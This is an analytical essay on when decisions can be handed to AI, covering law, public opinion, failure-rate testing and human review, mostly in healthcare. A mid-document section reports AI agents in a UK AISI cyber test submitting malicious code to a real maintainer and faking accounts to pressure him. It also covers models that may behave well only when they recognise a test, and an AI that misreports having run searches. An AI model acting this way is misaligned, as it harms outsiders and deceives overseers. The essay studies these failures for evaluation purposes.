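Some lawyers object to delegation because the person affected by a decision may have a right to have a human make it. The strongest anecdote for such a right is in Huq (2020), *A Right to a Human Decision*. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into the result. But Huq tests four possible grounds for the right and concludes that none supports it in general.

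Huq considers four concerns. The first is accuracy, on which machines often do better than people. The second is the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. The third is that the state should give reasons and treat each case individually, and the fourth is harm to society at large. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

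Huq also thinks dignity can favor machines, according to Cary Coglianese's *A Right to a Better Decision* in The Regulatory Review, because someone who has to expose their failings to a powerful and perhaps hostile stranger may find a machine less humiliating. That seems plausible for a welfare claimant with ten minutes before an overworked official, but less so for a patient who wants to discuss whether to continue treatment.

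Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of fair procedure, privacy and equality. He has in mind only high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare, which excludes many matters that now go to trial. According to Coglianese, he also accepts that machines may do worse than people at fundamental value choices, which puts him close to Robbins on those choices.

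Adams-Prassl (2026) agrees in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the European version of the right has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity. The paper looks to human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" rather than a general right to a human in the loop. For instance, people might set the standards beforehand and hear appeals afterwards, while the machine makes the individual decisions.

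### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have not waited for the philosophers. Some of their rules reserve a whole decision for people and others only part of one.

| Rule | What it reserves or forbids | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law), Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, if based solely on automated processing | Decide alone where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |
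| EU AI Act, prohibitions | Some uses outright, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Support a human assessment that already rests on facts about a crime |
| Illinois therapy law (2025) | Therapeutic decisions and therapeutic conversation with clients | Help licensed therapists with administration and similar support |
| California insurance law (in force since January 2025) | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Approve care |
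| US–China statement (November 2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not specified |

Article 22 depends heavily on the word "solely". If a bank employee signs whatever a credit-scoring program recommends, it is hard to say whether the employee or the program decided. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the score itself can count as the automated decision when the lender relies on it heavily. California's privacy rules also cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, as Wagner (2025) explains in *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. Similarly, Huq cites a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

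A 2025 act loosened Britain's version for decisions that don't involve specially protected data, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. Health data is specially protected, so software that renews prescriptions still faces the stricter rules.

The prohibitions in the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025. The Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026 for most such systems. Under amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, it would start by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

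California's insurance law is perhaps the cleverest of these because it restricts AI in only one direction. An AI may approve care by itself, but only a physician or another qualified professional may deny it on medical grounds. This keeps most of the speed of automation while leaving people to make the decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient most. Other tasks may need the opposite rule. Wrongly renewing a repeat prescription can be deadlier than wrongly withholding it, so a hospital might let an AI withhold renewals but not issue them.

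Human control of nuclear weapons is the easiest case because almost every method leads to it. Automating the launch decision would gain little, the loss could be unlimited, and nobody can estimate the chance of a fault from experience. Britain, France and the United States committed to human control in 2022, and the United States and China later made a similar statement. These are political promises that no court can enforce, and the US–China statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warning systems that inform it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts that the broader idea of "meaningful human control" also came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, because a person who is nominally in charge may be unable to keep up with the machine.

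### What the public would keep for people

Surveys are relevant if the choice of which tasks stay with people depends partly on what people will accept. In 2019, Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan asked people about 100 tasks taken from research papers, the media and everyday life. Respondents seldom wanted to give the AI full control and mostly preferred to have a person lead and the machine help. Of the four factors in the survey (motivation, difficulty, risk and trust), trust was the most closely related to how much they would delegate. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it records opinions about machines that most respondents had hardly used.

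Simon Friis and James Riley's *Performance or Principle* (2025), a newer survey of 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, separates doubts about AI's performance from objections of principle. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI's abilities at the time, and 58% if AI could outperform people at lower cost. But for 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, they found automation morally repugnant however good the AI was.

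So most of the resistance looks like it could change with better evidence, and a smaller part does not. Medicine probably meets both kinds. But we can't learn much about single tasks from a survey of whole occupations. People who would refuse an AI nurse may not mind if an AI renews their blood-pressure prescription.

Public opinion may matter even if Huq is right that the right to a human decision has no general foundation. Shany (2023) examines how lawmakers have justified new human rights, and lists broad political support among the grounds, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. But yielding to public pressure can make results worse. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after residents objected. The human method that replaced it found far fewer defective pipes.

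### When the AI makes fewer errors

Defenders of a principled limit have to answer cases like Flint. *Robophobia* argues that prejudice against non-human deciders harms people, and gives the example of rejecting self-driving cars because of a single fatal accident. In the invented case, if the service knew the AI was sound, keeping the task entirely with people would mean 30 more serious errors a year.

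Robbins can answer that case, because prescription renewals have right and wrong answers and people can test the AI on them. An AI that decides disability claims is a harder case. If officials get 10% of claims wrong and the AI gets 4% wrong, then in a year with 10,000 claims, insisting on officials produces 600 more wrong decisions. Robbins could reply that "disabled enough to qualify" is an evaluation, so the 4% has no clear meaning. But if the law defines the conditions well enough for auditors to agree on which decisions were wrong, the AI is mostly applying a standard that people set. If auditors can't agree, nobody can claim that the AI makes fewer errors. This objection to Robbins's principle therefore works only for tasks where auditors can agree on the errors.

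Anyone who relies on the arguments from responsibility and dignity doesn't have that way to avoid the problem, and has to explain why 600 people should receive the wrong decision so that a person can make it. Some claimants might accept the extra risk for themselves, but imposing it on all of them seems hard to justify. It would be better to let the AI decide and allow anyone it turns down to appeal to a person.

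### When people object to the machine itself

The opposite test is for people who decide by the total. Suppose some patients don't mind the AI's error rate but object to having a machine decide about them. Someone who goes by the total can count that objection as a cost. Delegation gains £2.3 million a year over 100,000 cases, or £23 a case, so if the average patient would give up more than £23 to have a person decide, delegation produces a net loss.

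This seems to misunderstand the objection. If the only problem were that patients feel bad when they learn that a machine decided, the easiest remedy would be not to tell them, and most people would think that made matters worse. People who prefer to calculate consequences can reply that secrets come out and damage trust. That is true, but it makes the case for honesty depend on the chance of discovery. If they instead rule out deception altogether, they have accepted a limit on principle themselves.

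Huq answers that the demand for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. Even if they do, a board has to decide for the patients it has now. Letting each patient ask for a person is often a less drastic solution than reserving the whole task for people.

### Putting a limit into the calculation

A principled limit and a decision analysis can be combined without turning the principle into a price. The board first removes the options that the principle forbids, then chooses the best of those that remain:

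Choose *d* from *A* to maximise E[NB(*d*)]

*A* is the set of permitted options. The loss from the limit is the difference in value between the best option overall and the best permitted one. In the invented case, suppose reviewers catch half of the AI's serious errors and patients who ask for a person are similar to those who don't.

| Limit | Best permitted option | Expected net benefit (QALYs a year) | Cost of the limit |
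|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI alone | 92 | 0 |
| Patients may insist on a person, and 10% do | AI alone for the other 90% | 83 | 9 |
| A person must approve every case | AI under human review | 81 | 11 |
| No AI in this task | People alone | 0 | 92 |

Requiring a person to approve every case means losing 11 QALYs a year, worth about £275,000. The rule would lose nothing if reviewers caught more than about 69% of errors, because the board would then choose review anyway. Banning AI from the task loses more than eight times as many QALYs, though people might defend both rules with the same words about human dignity. Giving patients the choice is the limit that loses the fewest, at least if few of them use it, and it also keeps some staff in practice in case the AI has to be withdrawn.

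The figures don't show whether a limit is right. Someone who believes that only a person may send another person to prison will keep that belief whether the limit loses 11 QALYs or 92. But many people hold their limits less firmly, and would want to know how many QALYs would be lost before deciding how widely to draw them. The board should also avoid counting the same objection twice, once as a forbidden option and again as a harm to patients.

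A limit also changes what research is worth. Without one, perfect information about the hidden fault is worth 25 QALYs a year. If a person must approve every case, it is worth 9, because a faulty AI would do less damage under review. If the board has ruled out AI altogether, it is worth nothing, since no finding could change the decision. A board that bans AI from a task therefore has no reason of its own to fund a study that might show how much the ban harms its patients, so someone else may have to fund it.

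## Can an AI's failure rate be known before it is used?

People disagree about how much such a study could show. Those who decide by expected value think that enough testing can replace the 10% chance of a hidden fault with an estimate reliable enough to act on, while those who prefer a worst-case rule think that tests will miss the failures that matter most. Each side is right about some systems. A test predicts the failure rate only if its cases resemble those the system will face in use, the system doesn't change, and it behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

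### How many cases a test needs

Even when all of that is true, a test has to be large because serious errors are rare. If the AI's true error rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. So *n* cases without an error give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Time at 100,000 cases a year |
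|---|---|---|
| 40 per 10,000 (the faulty AI) | 750 | 3 days |
| 5 per 10,000 (the staff) | 6,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 30 years |

A sound AI would usually fail the test in the second row. At 2 serious errors per 10,000 cases, it would make 1.2 errors in 6,000 cases on average, so it would have only a 30% chance of making none. To give it an 80% chance of passing at the same level of confidence, the service would need to test about 24,000 cases and allow up to six errors. That is three months' work, and experts would have to judge every case. The earlier background study could use only 1,000 cases because it assumed that the error rate was one of two known values.

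### When the test leaves a group out

Suppose the hidden fault affects only 1% of patients, perhaps those whose blood tests come from a different laboratory, and the AI makes a serious error in 38% of their cases. This adds 38 errors per 10,000 patients overall to the usual 2, giving the faulty AI's rate of 40.

| Test of 6,000 cases | Expected serious errors if the AI is sound | Expected serious errors if it is faulty |
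|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all patients | About 1 | About 24 |
| Sample without the affected group | About 1 | About 1 |

A random sample almost completely settles whether the AI is faulty. But when a sample excludes the affected group, each possible result is as likely if the AI is faulty as if it isn't, so the probability of a fault stays at 10%, even after six million cases.

The best argument for testing is that a random sample can expose a fault nobody has thought of. By the rule of three, 300 random cases give a 95% chance of including at least one patient from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and about 790 give a 95% chance of including at least one of the fault's errors. But a service can only sample the patients it has now. If staff think there is a 4% chance that a change next year, such as a new laboratory, will introduce a fault, then even a perfect test result leaves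 the probability of a fault at around 4%. That is far below the break-even point of 34%, but close to the 5% limit that applied when the service could never take the task back.

### What happened when clinical systems moved

The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by Epic, a supplier of patient-record software to many American hospitals. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found a 0.63 chance that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18%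 of all stays.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised its sepsis model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the original model did much better when they counted scores from late in a stay, after doctors had started to suspect sepsis, than when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Part of its apparent skill may therefore have come from data that reflected the suspicions of the doctors it was meant to warn.

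People often cite this case, fairly, as proof that developers' figures can't be trusted. Michigan got its result from ordinary records, so any hospital with similar records could have found the failure before switching the alerts on, though it seems that few had looked.

Patients also change over time. Subasri and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, studied models that predict death in hospital, using records of about 143,000 adults at seven Toronto hospitals. Predictions got worse when a model was moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not the reverse. The COVID-19 pandemic also caused shifts in the data that made predictions worse, and updating the model when a detector raised an alarm could reduce the harm. A difference between the test cases and the real ones is therefore a reason to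 check the error rate again, though the rate may not have changed.

A common worry about medical language models is that they score well on exams because the questions are familiar. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. The accuracy of six models fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points. Those models are now old, and current ones probably lose less accuracy. Still, an unusual prescription is more like the altered questions than the originals, so an exam score is weak evidence of how often a model will mishandle such prescriptions.

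### Detecting unfamiliar cases and referring them

If testing can't cover every future patient, the service might use a shift detector, which is software that compares incoming cases with the test cases and raises an alarm when they differ. In the invented case, the affected group is about 20 patients a week out of 1,900, and a detector that compares averages could take a long time to pick them up. A detector also can't catch a change that doesn't appear in the records. If doctors discover that two common drugs are dangerous together, the right answer changes for some patients, but their records look the same as before.

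Abstention means that the AI refers a case to staff when it is unsure. Suppose it refers 5% of cases, forgoing the savings on them. If those cases include the whole affected group, delegation gains about 124 QALYs a year whether or not the fault exists, compared with an average of 92 without abstention. If the AI is confident about the affected patients and refers other people instead, the average falls to about 86. Abstention raises the average gain if the AI refers more than about a sixth of the affected group. That threshold is low, but a test that leaves the group out can't show whether the AI will meet it.

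Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, adds a guarantee to this kind of referral. The hospital takes past cases with known answers, scores how badly the AI's output fitted the known answer in each, and finds the score that 95% of them stay below. For a new patient, the AI lists every answer that would score below that limit. It acts if the list has exactly one answer and otherwise refers the case. If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the AI is, though a poor AI will produce long lists.

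The guarantee is real but weaker than it sounds:

- A 95% guarantee still allows 500 errors per 10,000. Matching the staff's 5 would take a 99.95% guarantee, and at least 1,999 past cases before the AI could leave any answer off its list.
- It covers the average over all cases, including the ones the AI refers. If the AI acts on half the cases, all the errors could fall in that half and double the rate there.
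- An AI that was wrong about every patient in a 1% group could still satisfy a 99% guarantee.

A hospital can get a separate guarantee for any group of patients it names in advance, if it has enough past cases from that group. Barber and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for every kind of patient. The ordinary guarantee no longer holds when the patients change, and correcting it requires knowing how they have changed.

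### When the system may recognise the test

Unlike a sepsis formula, which always gives the same record the same score, a general-purpose AI agent may handle the same task differently when it is being tested. The clearest recent evidence of this comes from an accident.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs by its model Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's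 software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. This rate comes from one challenge with internet access on and some safeguards off, so it can't be applied to a hospital. It is more useful as a reminder that a list of failure modes can be incomplete, since few boards would have thought to include that the AI might invent colleagues to vouch for its work.

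To test whether the incident was a fluke, AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the attack | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
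|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

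The two zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. By the rule of three, no attacks in 300 runs is compatible with a true attack rate of 1%, or more if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so its rate could be higher where attacking is easier.

The ranking of models also depends on the test cases. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's scenarios, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, since ordinary coding work contains few of the situations that AISI built. Astra's attack rate is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated,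 so it might act differently on a real network.

Low rates are also hard to interpret because a model may suspect it is being tested. The possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether the model would stay within its limits, appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The possibility appeared much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning, and those models attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether those models are better behaved or better at spotting a test.

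Suppose, in the invented case, that a faulty AI would certainly fail a test it mistook for real work, but has some chance of recognising that the whole test is a test and behaving well throughout. If the probability of a fault is 10% before the test, a clean result lowers it to 0.2% when the chance of recognition is 2%, to 4.8% when it is 45%, and only to 9.1% when it is 90%. Mythos 5's two figures, used here only as an illustration, lead to very different conclusions from the same clean result, and adding more cases of the same kind would not help.

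Asking a model what it would do cannot replace testing what it does. The AISI team restarted the original incident from a summary of the model's earlier work, edited to include up to 16 corrections indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 corrections, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, although it usually answered correctly when asked separately whether attacking would harm a real person. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked when they said doing so would cause harm, though for some of them the gap between answers and actions nearly vanished when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

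### What an outside reviewer could confirm

Anthropic publishes its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models whose aims or behaviour differ from what their developers intended. Its August 2026 report raised the rating for high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed that part of the report in October.

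Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

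METR's reason for agreeing won't hold for long, because a low probability that depends on limited ability must rise as ability grows, unless something else improves. The doubt about methods is more serious. If Anthropic's evidence would look much the same at a higher level of risk, it can't lower anyone's estimate of that risk by much. A service whose sample leaves out the affected group has the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", but concedes among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale.

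METR was considering catastrophes, so none of this gives a hospital board a failure rate for prescription renewals. It does suggest that the board should not adopt a low figure from the developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the published tests.

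Even past failures are hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe. The average rate is therefore about one in 120 million, but all four cases came from tests by the same outside partner, who had mistakenly left the internet connected. The average over all transcripts is almost no guide to the rate under those conditions.

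### Predictions that someone can score

The disagreement would narrow a lot if developers and hospitals published predicted failure rates before a system was used and somebody checked them afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried something close to this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of replies showing a given kind of misbehaviour was the new model's predicted rate. For GPT-5.4, they fixed predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use, although the method included a change made after the release.

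The approach, which uses simulated conversations, makes tests harder to recognize. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Over three releases, predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall. A board would most want to know about behaviours whose rates change substantially, and the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

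The worst prediction error was for how often the AI used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In the invented case, the faulty AI's error rate is 20 times the sound one's, so an underestimate this large could make a faulty system look sound. Most of the large prediction errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. Williams and colleagues calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which would be accurate enough for many decisions.

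They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and their audit after release found none. This small success is interesting because the forecast covered failures that nobody had listed. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The study also left out business customers and software that connects directly to the model, which is how a hospital would probably use it.

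For a delegated clinical task, the hospital or supplier could register the expected number of serious errors per 10,000 cases for each main group of patients, along with the probability that the true rate is more than, for example, four times higher. An independent reviewer would count the errors, including kinds not listed in advance. If predictions from local background tests usually came within a factor of two or three of the observed rate, even after the system was updated or the patients changed, there would be much less reason to distrust probabilities. If the predictions were repeatedly wrong by a factor of 20, mostly for systems that had changed, a worst-case rule would look much wiser.

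The 10% estimate could also be tested. If a panel gives each of 30 unrelated systems a 10% chance of a hidden fault, about three should turn out to have one. If the panel is right, there is a 4% chance of finding none and a 3% chance of finding seven or more, so either result would discredit its estimates. Systems built on the same model would provide less evidence, because they could all share one fault. There appears to be no record yet of how such estimates have turned out for clinical AI that acts alone. Smaller probabilities would take far longer to check. By the rule of three, confirming that the chance of a fault is below 1% takes about 300 unrelated systems with no faults.

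## Do people checking the AI make outcomes safer?

If tests can't establish an AI's failure rate beforehand, the obvious precaution is to have a person check its work. Most rules against delegation require this, as do legal duties of human oversight. Checking makes patients safer only if the reviewer catches enough of the AI's serious errors without changing too many of its right answers to wrong ones.

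### How many errors reviewers have to catch

In the hypothetical example, the AI costs £5 per case and human review adds £10. At these costs, reviewing every case does better on average than full delegation only if reviewers catch more than about 69% of the AI's serious errors. The table shows the yearly payoffs in QALYs at different values of this catch rate, *q*.

| Share of errors caught | AI sound | AI faulty | Expected (QALYs a year) | Expected if a review costs £15, not £10 |
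|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 110 | 110 | 90 |
| 80% | 106 | 30 | 98 | 78 |
| 50% | 100 | −90 | 81 | 61 |
| 20% | 94 | −210 | 64 | 44 |
| No review | 130 | −250 | 92 | 92 |

If a review costs £15 instead of £10, the catch rate needed to keep a faulty AI from doing worse than staff rises from 72.5% to 77.5%. Even with perfect reviewers, the average outcome would then be slightly worse than under full delegation. The extra £5 per review means 20 fewer QALYs a year, so it would have to raise the catch rate by about 34 percentage points to make up for that loss.

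The table assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching errors whether the AI is sound or faulty, which is probably optimistic. They may grow used to an AI that is nearly always right, or the fault may be hard for them to see. In the average, a faulty AI's errors together have more than twice the weight of a sound AI's, because there are so many more of them. If reviewers caught 80% of a sound AI's errors but only 40% of a faulty one's, review would be worth 82 QALYs a year, less than delegation.

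Reviewers can also make things worse. A sound AI makes only 20 serious errors in 100,000 cases. Even if reviewers caught all 20, they would cancel the benefit if they also turned 20 correct decisions into serious errors. Staff working alone make 50 serious errors in 100,000 cases.

### People, AI and both together

The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising where people alone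 outperformed the AI alone.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. A board that already has a good AI needs that comparison to decide whether to keep its human reviewers.

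I would not rely heavily on the 0.35. The benchmark is a little too high, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever was raised by chance. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and the human audits of the automated pipeline covered only 30 papers at each stage. More importantly for delegation, these are mostly average scores on ordinary tasks. A team could have a mediocre average and still catch the rare error that kills someone, or have a good average and miss it.

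A smaller medical experiment shows the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which it did help physicians modestly. The reviewer's experience also seems to matter. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

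### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Experiments on this bias come closest to measuring *q*, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

In one study that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of readings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. If reviewers in the invented case caught errors at those rates, even the best group would be far below the 69% at which review starts to do better than delegation.

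These figures aren't quite the rates at which readers would catch AI errors in a real service. The AI was simulated, nothing depended on the readings, and a wrong category on a mammogram is not always a serious error. The AI was also set to be wrong far more often than a deployed system would be. That could bias the result either way, since readers who see many errors might become suspicious, while readers who see one a month might stop looking.

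An AI's missed findings may be worse than its wrong ones. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also covers, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Training, the usual remedy, didn't stop wrong AI advice from misleading people in a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether the course helped somewhat. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when it appeared to come from a human expert, so the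 problem isn't limited to advice from AI.

### Trusting the AI too little

In other experiments, people make nearly the opposite mistake. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes the main design of an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, with and without the AI's assessment and with and without the patient's history. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI to focus on information the human isn't already using.

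Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how to divide work between people and AI. They had members of the public judge whether statements were true, with estimates from GPT-4o adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true. They used a first round with 1,501 participants to work out which cases to automate, then tested the resulting policies in a second round.

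| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | About 73.3% |
| AI where it is confident, people alone on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI where it is confident, people who see its estimate on the rest | 74.9% |

People improved on the AI's results, but almost entirely by taking over the cases where it was unsure. Showing them the AI's estimate on those cases made no detectable difference. On the cases where the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had copied its answers, mostly because they were overconfident. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided.

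Findings that reviewers trust AI too much are compatible with findings that they trust it too little, because the same reviewer can easily do both. Reviewers need to be able to tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. Those who can't will overrule some good outputs and pass some bad ones, and telling them to trust the AI more, or less, only trades one mistake for the other.

The fact-checkers were laypeople, and a false statement on a website is less harmful than an overdose. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that with a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still send people some cases, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

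In the invented case, this policy would have the same weakness as abstention. If the AI is confident about the patients affected by the hidden fault, their cases would go through without human review.

### Mammography screening

The strongest evidence in favour of combining people and AI is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas.

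| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The cancers that appear between screenings matter most here because they include those the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported them in January, after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of these cancers with AI support, 82 against 93. The count is correct, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer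 to 18% more, so the safer conclusion is the one the trial was designed to test, that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. The evidence that AI support increased sensitivity is stronger. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

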